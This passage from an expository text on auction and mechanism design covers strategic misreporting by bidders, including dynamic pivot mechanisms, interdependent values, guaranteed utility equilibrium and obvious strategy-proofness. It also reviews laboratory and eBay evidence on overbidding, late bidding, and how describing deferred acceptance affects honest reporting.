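If Nina reports 5, waiting is worth 0.9 × (½ × 8 + ½ × 5) = 5.85, so Jane waits. If Nina reports 7, waiting is worth 6.75, so Jane sells to her today. Under the dynamic pivot mechanism, Nina then pays 3.60, the expected value that tomorrow's buyer loses.

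| Chance of a rival, according to Nina | Expected gain from reporting 5 | Gain from reporting 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.50 | 1.40 |
| 50% | 2.25 | 1.40 |
| 100% | 0 | 1.40 |

Nina does best to be honest if she shares Jane's forecast, but she expects to gain more by lying if she thinks the chance is above about 69%. Parkes notes that online VCG has the same weakness.

If Nina had to buy today or not at all, Jane's forecast would set a price of 3.60. Honesty would then be a dominant strategy for Nina even if the forecast was wrong, though a bad forecast could still lead Jane to sell to the wrong person.

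Agents may need to share more than a forecast when their own actions affect what everyone learns. *A Theory of Dynamic Mechanism Design with Endogenous Information and Hidden Actions* (Tian, 2026) uses joint perfect Bayesian equilibrium for such cases. An agent's reports and hidden actions must together be its best choice given its beliefs, whatever it might have observed, so it can't gain by lying first and then acting differently. The agents start from a common prior and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule wherever it applies.

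### When values depend on other people's information

If an agent's value depends on what others know, the others' lies can hurt that agent even when everyone reports once and nobody can react. In the earlier auction of drilling rights, each of two firms values the rights at its own estimate plus half of its rival's. Suppose the mechanism always awards the rights to the firm with the higher estimate, and the rival reports 40. The price must then be one at which the other firm would want to win if its estimate were just above 40 and lose if it were just below.

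The right price is 40 if the rival's true estimate is 0, 60 if it is 40, and 80 if it is 80. The mechanism can base the price only on the report, so no price works in every case. Chung and Ely (2019) note in *Efficient and Dominance Solvable Auctions with Interdependent Valuations* that when values are interdependent, no efficient mechanism gives agents dominant strategies in general.

The earlier auction charges 60 here, which is the right price if the rival is honest. But the auction also has an ex post equilibrium in which the firms are not honest. Suppose estimates run from 0 to 100, one firm always reports 100, and the other always reports 0. The first firm wins and pays nothing. The second would have to pay 150 to win, which is the most the rights could ever be worth to it. Neither firm can gain by changing its report, even when the losing firm has the higher estimate.

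Chung and Ely ask when bidders could rule out such equilibria by reasoning about which reports make sense. A firm with an estimate of 60 knows the rights are worth between 60 and 110 to it. Since the price is one and a half times the rival's report, reporting less than 40 or more than about 73 can only hurt it. Once each firm knows the other has excluded such reports, a report reveals more about the rival's estimate, so both firms can exclude more reports.

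With two bidders, this process leads to the efficient outcome under a standard condition, roughly that a bidder's information affects its own value more than its rival's. With more bidders, in Chung and Ely's model, where values are weighted sums of everyone's information, a bidder's own information must count for more than all the others' combined. Four firms that each add half of every rival's estimate don't meet this condition, because the rivals' weights add up to 1.5. Another mechanism might still work, since the usual revelation principle doesn't apply to this kind of reasoning.

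Even ex post incentive compatibility can be out of reach when agents have more than one piece of private information. Suppose one firm knows both x, the savings from its own equipment, and y, the value of the oil. The rights are worth x + y to it and 7 + y/2 to its rival:

| x | y | Value to the informed firm | Value to its rival | Efficient winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0 | 11 | 7 | Informed firm |
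| 0 | 11 | 11 | 12.50 | Rival |

The informed firm values the rights at 11 in both cases, so at any price other than 11 it makes the same choice in both. A price of 11 would fail if the firm valued the rights at 12, because the same conflict would arise.

Chung and Ely credit Jehiel and Moldovanu with impossibility results for such cases in 2001. In *The Limits of Ex Post Implementation* (2006), Jehiel and colleagues also considered rules that needn't be efficient. They proved that, except in special cases, a deterministic rule is ex post incentive compatible only if it chooses the same outcome whatever agents report. Any other rule would require certain trade-offs between the pieces of an agent's information to be the same for every agent, and a slight change in values is enough to make them differ.

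### Hiding good news from a rival

When bidders with interdependent values arrive over time, a bidder may report late to keep information from its rivals. *Online Auctions for Bidders with Interdependent Values* (Constantin, Ito and Parkes, 2007) gives an example with three bidders, such as companies trying to buy an internet portal. When a company leaves, the seller sells to it if its value is then the highest.

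The companies' own estimates are 600, 690 and 900. The first company's value is 60% of its own estimate plus 40% of the highest other estimate it could learn before leaving. The third company always values the portal at 700.

If the third company reports before the first leaves, its high estimate raises the first company's value to 720, and the first company buys the portal. If the third company waits until the first has left, the first company's value is only 636, below the second's 678, so the seller keeps the portal. When the second company leaves, its value is 698, just below the third's. The third then buys the portal for slightly less than 698 and gains about 2.

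Constantin and colleagues remove this incentive by also checking whether the company would have stopped earlier bidders from winning if it had arrived sooner. In the example, the company would need an estimate of at least 1,000. Their auction is ex post incentive compatible if the seller knows when bidders will leave.

No reasonable auction can ensure honest reporting if bidders can also lie about their departures. Suppose a company with a low estimate is alone when it arrives and doesn't win. Later arrivals may bring news that raises the item's value to the company, which will then wish it had reported a higher estimate. To prevent this regret, the seller would eventually have to sell to any company that arrived alone, however low its estimate.

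### What honesty can guarantee

Since honesty can't be best against every reaction, some recent work looks instead at how much an honest agent can be sure of gaining. Csóka and Viczián (2026), in *Risk-minimizing GUE-implementations of truthful reporting in a Dynamic Social Choice Problem*, use guaranteed utility equilibrium, or GUE. In their setting, agents pay one another and the mechanism chooses the plan with the highest expected total value. Honest reporting is a GUE if, for every agent i and every strategy s₋ᵢ that the others might use, even in collusion,

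E[uᵢ(honest, s₋ᵢ)] ≥ E[uᵢ(everyone honest)].

Dominance compares an agent's honest gain with what it could get by lying, while GUE compares it with what the agent would get if the others were honest. An agent in a GUE might do better by lying in response to others' lies, but on average those lies can't hurt it. The two-day auction fails this test, because an honest Alice gains 8 if Bob is honest and 4 if he uses his strategy.

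*Prior-free Collusion-proof Dynamic Mechanisms* describes the guarantee as an outside option within the mechanism. In any equilibrium, each agent must get at least its guaranteed amount, or it would switch to honest reporting. These amounts add up to the highest possible expected total, so no agent can get more than its guarantee. Each agent's expected gain is therefore the same in every equilibrium.

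Other researchers have adapted the idea. *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness* (2026) applies it to games where players choose actions rather than report types. *A 1.283 Price-of-Anarchy Bound for the Repeated Virtual First-Price Auction* (2026) studies repeated auctions with artificial credits and shows that the best outcome is at most 1.283 times as good as any equilibrium, which is a weaker guarantee than full efficiency.

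Csóka's mechanism from the previous section satisfies the GUE condition. Athey and Segal's balanced mechanism generally satisfies it only with two agents, so two-agent examples can hide its failure with three or more.

GUE still requires a shared model. Csóka and Viczián assume that everyone knows the initial state and the probabilities of later changes, that agents' information is independent, and that values are private. Their new payment rules also work only if agents report simultaneously within each period.

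The guarantee holds only on average, so they look for payments that reduce risk. In one example, three people decide who gets a calf, and each values it at a random amount between 0 and 1. The least risky payments reduce the total variance of the three people's gains from 0.145, under d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's payments, to 0.032.

### Would anyone behave like Bob?

Parkes calls Mia's strategy "crazy", and carrying it out would hurt her. If Kate is honest, Mia wins the second cone with her bid of 1,000 and pays 80 for something worth 60 to her. Bob likewise loses 4 if he has to bid 20 on Tuesday. If nobody would carry out such a strategy, ex post incentive compatibility may be enough for a designer. Dobzinski uses "truthful" to mean that honesty is an ex post equilibrium.

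Wang and Zheng cite a 2021 result by Rubinstein and colleagues that a dynamic mechanism with dominant strategies may also need exponentially more communication than one with an ex post equilibrium. They describe a compromise by Nagel and Saitto called as-if dominance, under which an agent's strategy only has to be best against "naive" deviations by others.

But a reaction doesn't have to be costly to make Alice lie. Suppose Bob drops the threat and bids his true value of 6 on Tuesday if Alice bid at least 6 on Monday. He still bids 0 if she bid less. The table gives their total gains over the two days:

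| Bob's bid on Tuesday | Alice honest | Alice bids 5 on Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Always 6 | Alice 8, Bob 0 | Alice 4, Bob 1 |
| 20 or 0 | Alice 4, Bob −4 | Alice 10, Bob 1 |
| 6 or 0 | Alice 8, Bob 0 | Alice 10, Bob 1 |

With the last strategy, Bob never does worse than he would by bidding honestly, because Alice will outbid him on Tuesday anyway. If she bids 5 on Monday, both are better off than if they were both honest, and the seller collects 5 instead of 12. Neither can gain by changing strategy, so this is an equilibrium, and it needs no explicit agreement or threat.

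Beliefs can have a similar effect even when agents don't try to share the gains. In *Sequential Preference Revelation in Incomplete Information Settings*, Schummer and Velez (2021) found that asking agents in turn can create equilibria in which some strictly prefer to lie, even when the underlying rule is truthful. This happens when an honest report would mislead later agents about other people's preferences. A later agent might conclude, for instance, that her own report can't matter, and so have no reason to be honest. Schummer and Velez also give conditions under which every equilibrium leaves agents as well off as honesty would.

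The case for ignoring reactions is therefore strongest when strangers meet once and reacting would leave them worse off. It is much weaker when the same few firms bid against each other every week. A firm can then accept a loss on a threat if this makes its rivals bid less in later auctions, and letting a rival win may cost it nothing.

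## Do people report truthfully and on time in experiments and real auctions?

Strategies like Bob's can't work in a second-price auction held once among strangers who bid at the same time. If people bid honestly anywhere, they should do so there. Experimenters can check whether subjects bid honestly because they set the item's value for each subject and pay the winner that value in cash, minus the price.

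### Overbidding in sealed auctions

Levin, Kagel and Harstad (1987), in *Information Impact and Allocation Rules in Auctions with Affiliated Private Values*, found that prices in such auctions were persistently above the level honest bidding would have produced. Kagel and Levin (1993), in *Independent Private Value Auctions*, looked at individual bids. Their subjects, business and economics students in Houston, bid in groups of five or ten for an item whose value to each bidder was between $0 and $28.30. After every round, the experimenters showed everyone all the bids and values.

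| Bid compared with value | Five bidders | Ten bidders |
|---|---|---|
| Below | 5.7% | 9.6% |
| Within 5 cents | 27.0% | 32.5% |
| Above | 67.2% | 57.9% |

The students took the auction rules into account, since about nine in ten of their bids in first-price auctions were below their value. In second-price auctions, they tended to bid a roughly fixed amount above their value, whether that value was high or low.

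Kagel and Levin attribute overbidding to weak feedback. Bidding above one's value seems to improve the chance of winning at no cost, and it usually does no visible harm. With five bidders, the winner lost money in about a quarter of the auctions, so any one bidder lost money only about 5% of the time. Bidders learned little even when they did lose money. Only 2 of 21 subjects ended the experiment with a run of five or more exactly honest bids. Some earlier experimenters had reported that bidders learn to be honest, but their experiments prohibited bids above value.

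People make mistakes even when they have no rivals. *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment by Cason and Plott in which subjects named a price for a card they knew to be worth $2. A random price took the place of a rival bid, so the dominant strategy was to name $2. On their first attempt, five out of six subjects named a different price.

### Ascending auctions and obvious dominance

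In an ascending auction, a bidder only decides when to drop out, and dropping out at her value is equivalent to an honest sealed bid. Bidders in the 1987 experiment settled on this strategy after a few rounds of overbidding. One difference between the formats is that a bidder who stays in beyond her value and wins always loses money, whereas a sealed overbid often wins at a price below the bidder's value.

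Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, proposed a more general explanation. Take any point in a mechanism where a strategy sᵢ first departs from an alternative s′ᵢ. The strategy is obviously dominant if, at every such point,

min uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ max uᵢ(s′ᵢ, s₋ᵢ),

where the minimum and maximum each range over everything the others might do that is consistent with reaching that point. The worst result of the recommended strategy must be at least as good as the best result of the alternative. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if every agent has an honest strategy that meets this condition.

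Suppose Alice values a painting at 80. In a sealed second-price auction, an honest bid might lose and gain her nothing, while a bid of 100 might win at a price of zero and gain her 80. She can see that honesty is better only by comparing the two bids against each possible rival bid. In an ascending auction, she doesn't need to work through those cases. If the price has reached 60, leaving gains her nothing, and staying until 80 can't lose her money. Once the price reaches 80, staying longer can't gain her anything.

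Li compared two auction formats in an experiment with 144 students in 36 groups of four. Half the groups played ten rounds of a sealed-bid second-price auction, and half played ten rounds of an ascending auction. In the first five rounds, the second-highest bid differed from the second-highest value by an average of $8.04 in the sealed-bid auction and $3.19 in the ascending one. In the last five rounds, the average gaps were $4.99 and $1.77. These errors were large, since an honest winner could expect to earn only about $4.

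The students then took turns, in order of priority, to receive one of four cash prizes. Some submitted a ranking of all four in advance, while others chose from the remaining prizes when their turn came. Ranking the prizes by value is a dominant strategy but not an obvious one, because an honest list might win the third-best prize in one case and a dishonest list the second-best in another. When students submitted lists, 36% of games ended differently than they would have if everyone had been honest, compared with 7% when they chose in turn.

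Both experiments repeated the game within fixed groups, which can stop a strategy from being dominant, as it did in the two-day auction. But Li also had 404 people play the prize game once for higher stakes, and the corresponding figures were 40% and 8%.

### Which part of the clock helps?

Zhang reports that Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch repeated Li's auctions in 2022 with intermediate versions, to separate the effects of several differences between sealed and ascending auctions. In one version, subjects submitted a sealed bid and then watched a rising clock determine the result. The clock didn't change the game, so it couldn't make honesty obviously dominant, but it removed about half of the gap in honest bidding between the sealed and ascending auctions. Letting subjects decide during the auction, which does make honesty obviously dominant, removed another 12% of the gap, which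 wasn't statistically significant. Showing them when rivals dropped out accounted for almost 40%, although that information shouldn't affect an honest bidder.

Zhang suggests that the clock leads people to compare neighbouring bids. If Alice values a painting at $80.50 and considers raising her bid from $81 to $82, the change matters only if the highest rival bid falls between those two amounts, and she would then overpay. Repeating this comparison leads her to an honest bid from any starting point. Zhang's account doesn't rule out the possibility that the clock simply gives better feedback.

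Obvious dominance seems to matter more in the prize game. In an experiment by Bó and Hakimov that Zhang reports, 72% of play was honest when people submitted lists and 75% when they picked one object at a time under rules that were not obviously strategy-proof. With obviously strategy-proof rules, 98% was honest, although people did not get better objects.

*Testing the simplicity of strategy-proof mechanisms* (2024) compares ways of dividing a fixed amount among people who each have an ideal share. According to Zhang's summary, an obviously strategy-proof procedure led to more actions consistent with honesty than asking people to report their ideal shares directly, but groups reached the intended division no more often. The comparison is imperfect because the 46 subjects who used the obviously strategy-proof procedure took part in 2021, while the 52 who reported directly took part in 2017.

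The definition also misses some kinds of difficulty. A Sudoku puzzle has an obviously dominant solution, because a correct grid wins and every other grid loses, but knowing this doesn't help anyone find the correct grid.

### Why bidders wait on eBay

Bidders on eBay enter a maximum price, and the site bids for them, raising their bid only as much as needed to keep them ahead. The bidder with the highest maximum wins and pays slightly more than the second-highest maximum. If everyone entered one maximum and never changed it, this would be close to a second-price auction. eBay used to advise people to enter their true maximum early.

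But bidders can see the current price and raise their maximum until the auction closes. Suppose Alice values a lamp at 80 and Bob values it at 70. Bob may enter 70 on the first day, or he may start at 20 and raise his bid only when somebody outbids him. Alice can bid 80 at once or wait until the last seconds, when there is a 20% risk that her bid won't arrive in time. Ignoring the small increments, her expected gains are:

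| Bob's strategy | Alice bids 80 at once | Alice bids 80 at the last moment |
|---|---|---|
| Enters 70 on the first day | 10 | 8 |
| Starts at 20 and responds when outbid | 10 | 48 |

Neither time is always better, so Alice has no dominant time to bid. A late bid also protects her from a seller who uses a false account to push up the price, because it leaves the seller no time to respond.

Amazon's auctions, which otherwise had similar rules, continued until ten minutes had passed without a bid. Bob could always answer a late bid there, so Alice would take the risk of waiting without the advantage. In *Last-Minute Bidding and the Rules for Ending Second-Price Auctions*, Roth and Ockenfels compared the two sites using 480 auctions from 1999 and 2000, with 2,279 bidders. For Amazon, they measured each bid's timing against the deadline that would have applied without that bid.

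| Auctions with a bid in the last five minutes | Computers | Antiques |
|---|---|---|
| eBay | 40% | 59% |
| Amazon | About 3% | About 3% |

Procrastination can't explain this pattern, since it should affect both sites equally. More experienced bidders also bid later on eBay but, if anything, earlier on Amazon. The difference between computers and antiques suggests that some bidders were hiding information. When a known expert bids early, others learn that the antique is genuine, much as an early report from a well-informed company raised its rival's value in the internet portal example.

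Roth and Ockenfels also sent questions to 368 people who had bid in the last minute on eBay. A fifth replied, and 91% of those said they usually planned to bid late, mostly to avoid a bidding war. They knew the risks, as 86% had at least once started a bid that didn't arrive before the auction closed. Less than 10%, mostly beginners, seemed not to understand that eBay would bid for them.

### The same rules in the laboratory

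People choose which site to use, and eBay was much larger, so the ending rule might not have caused the whole difference. Ariely, Ockenfels and Roth (2005), in *An experimental analysis of ending rules in Internet auctions*, therefore assigned the rules at random to 30 groups of six people. Bidders, each with a value between $6 and $10, competed in pairs in a series of auctions. In an early stage, they could respond to each other's bids until nobody wanted to bid again. Each could then make one late bid.

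| Ending rule | Chance that a late bid arrives | Bidders who bid late in the first auction | In the eighteenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 100% | About 40% | About 80% |
| Fixed | 80% | About 40% | About 50% |
| Extended after a late bid | 80% | About 40% | About 10% |

The ending rule alone was therefore enough to produce the pattern seen on the two sites.

The experiment also helps to explain why people wait. Bidders waited more often when every late bid was certain to arrive than when some could fail, which suggests that most were taking advantage of rivals who, like Bob, raise their bids only when outbid. Another possible motive is the chance that a rival's late bid will fail. When each late bid has an 80% chance of arriving, each of two bidders has a 16% chance of being the only one whose bid gets through, and can then win at the minimum price, so both can gain by holding back. If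 this had been the main motive, bidders would have waited less often when late bids were certain to arrive.

Late bidders may still have been honest about their values. When the auction had a fixed closing time, the median final bid approached the bidder's full value as people gained experience. It stayed lower when late bids extended the auction, because a bidder who was already ahead had no reason to bid more. Even in a sealed auction that Ariely and colleagues ran for comparison, fewer than 20% of subjects bid above their value, far below the rate in Houston, and inexperienced bidders tended to bid too little.

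Waiting to bid reduced efficiency when late bids could be lost. Among experienced bidders in auctions with a fixed closing time, the one with the higher value won 98% of the time when late bids always arrived, but 88% of the time when a fifth of them were lost.

### Choosing among many auctions

A buyer who wants one common product on eBay has the same problem as Kate in Jane's original ice cream auctions, because the product may sell for less in the next auction. Juda and Parkes (2006), in *The Sequential Auction Problem on eBay*, studied 1,956 auctions of one model of Dell monitor, which sold for $240 on average. Most bidders could have chosen among dozens of auctions, but only about a third of those with a choice placed bids in more than one.

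Among the 508 people who bid in several auctions and bought one monitor, 40% paid over $10 more than the closing price of another auction they had bid in. Of the 2,216 people who bid in several auctions and won nothing, 19% had made a losing bid over $10 higher than the closing price of another auction they had bid in. Some of these cases may not have been mistakes, because the closing price doesn't show the winner's maximum bid, and a higher bid in the cheaper auction might still have lost.

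As a remedy, Juda and Parkes propose that sellers auction options instead of goods. An option is free to hold and gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy at a stated price. Each buyer must use a software agent and tells it once how much she values the item and how long she can wait. The agent bids for an option and, if it wins, keeps monitoring later auctions. If she could have got a lower price by entering one of those instead, the agent lowers the price of her option to match. When her waiting time ends, the agent buys the item if the price is no higher than her value, and otherwise returns the option.

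The agent has to match the price a buyer would have paid by waiting, not the lowest price anyone pays. Suppose there is one auction on Monday and one on Tuesday. Kate values the item at 8 and can buy only on Monday. Leo and Mia value it at 6 and 4 and can wait until Tuesday. If everyone is honest, Kate wins on Monday and Leo wins on Tuesday for 4. If Leo claims a value of 10, he wins Monday's option at a price of 8, and Mia wins Tuesday's at zero because nobody else is left. If the agent matched Mia's price, Leo would get the item free by lying. Instead, the agent charges Leo 4, because he would have faced Mia's bid of 4 if he had waited until Tuesday. This is the same price he would have paid by being honest.

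Each buyer gets the lowest price available during her stay, and honest, immediate reporting is a dominant strategy. For buyers who want one item, the scheme is equivalent to an auction by Hajiaghayi and colleagues. It also works for buyers who want bundles.

Juda and Parkes simulated the scheme using the timing of the real auctions. If each bidder's true value was no more than her highest observed bid, average revenue hardly changed, but the winners valued the monitor about 7% more than the winners on eBay did. If true values were 15% higher than those bids, which they considered more realistic, the average price rose from $240 to $276. But Juda and Parkes assumed that the simulated buyers were honest. Real buyers would have to recognise that honesty was best, and sellers would have to wait for payment until the buyer's stay ended.

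### Explaining the guarantee

People also misreport when the stakes are much higher than a monitor. *The Mechanism Is Truthful, Why Aren't You?* (2017) reviews evidence from several countries on deferred acceptance, the procedure that matches students to schools. A substantial share of participants didn't report their true preferences. Misreporting was more common among people with lower cognitive ability and those who expected stronger competition.

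One possible remedy is to explain the procedure as a menu that the participant can't influence. *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants* (Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 542 people. Each ranked four cash prizes in ten rounds against three computerised rivals. Everyone faced the same procedure but received one of five descriptions of it, none of which advised honesty. Afterwards, they answered 18 questions about whether misreporting could help.

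| Description | Average score on the questions | Honest rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no information | 54% | 48% |
| Standard account of the steps | 56% | 56% |
| Steps for computing the menu | 58% | 50% |
| Textbook definition of truthfulness | 62% | 53% |
| Menu principle, without the steps | 71% | 59% |

Knowing how the procedure worked didn't teach people that honest reporting was their best strategy. After training on the standard steps, 76% calculated a full result correctly on their first attempt, but the group as a whole scored barely better on the questions than people who had learned almost nothing. Telling people only the menu principle worked best. Computing the menu was harder than following the standard steps, and that difficulty may have distracted people from the principle.

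Better understanding improved behaviour only slightly on average. People who scored below about 75% ranked the prizes honestly about half the time, and higher scores within that range made little difference. Most people who scored above about 80% were honest in 80% to 100% of rounds. This pattern suggests that a partial explanation may achieve very little. But people who score well may also be more attentive in general, so we can't conclude from the scores alone that understanding caused the honesty.

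Menus have helped in some mechanisms but not others. Zhang reports that a similar description increased honesty when people voted and the median vote won, but made no difference in a second-price auction with five bidders.

### Can bidders trust the seller?

Even a bidder who understands the rules may doubt that the seller will follow them. If Alice expects the seller in a sealed second-price auction to insert a false bid just below hers, she is effectively in a first-price auction and should bid less than her value.

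In a 2020 article, Mohammad Akbarpour and Shengwu Li call an auction credible if the seller can't gain by breaking the rules in a way that no bidder could detect. A first-price auction is credible because the winner pays her own bid, so the seller can't raise the price by inventing a rival, but honest bidding isn't a dominant strategy. They showed that, under standard assumptions, an auction that maximises revenue can't be both credible and truthful if everyone bids just once. An ascending auction with the right reserve price can be both.

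Suppose Alice and Bob have values spread evenly between 0 and 100, and the seller sets the best reserve price, 50. Bob drops out at 60. The seller can sell to Alice for 60 now, or pretend that Bob is still bidding until the price reaches 70. Alice has a 75% chance of staying in until 70, so cheating would bring the seller only 52.50 on average. Unlike a seller who has already opened Alice's sealed bid, this seller doesn't know how high she will go.

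The reserve price matters because without one, Bob might drop out at 20, and the seller could then pretend that Bob was still bidding until the price reached 50. The seller would expect to earn 31.25 this way instead of 20.

Alice should still stay in until the price reaches 80, even if she suspects that her rival is imaginary. The seller's lie may cost her money, but she can't avoid that by leaving early. Li proved more generally that an outcome rule can be obviously strategy-proof exactly when a planner could carry it out by promising each agent only things that the agent could check.
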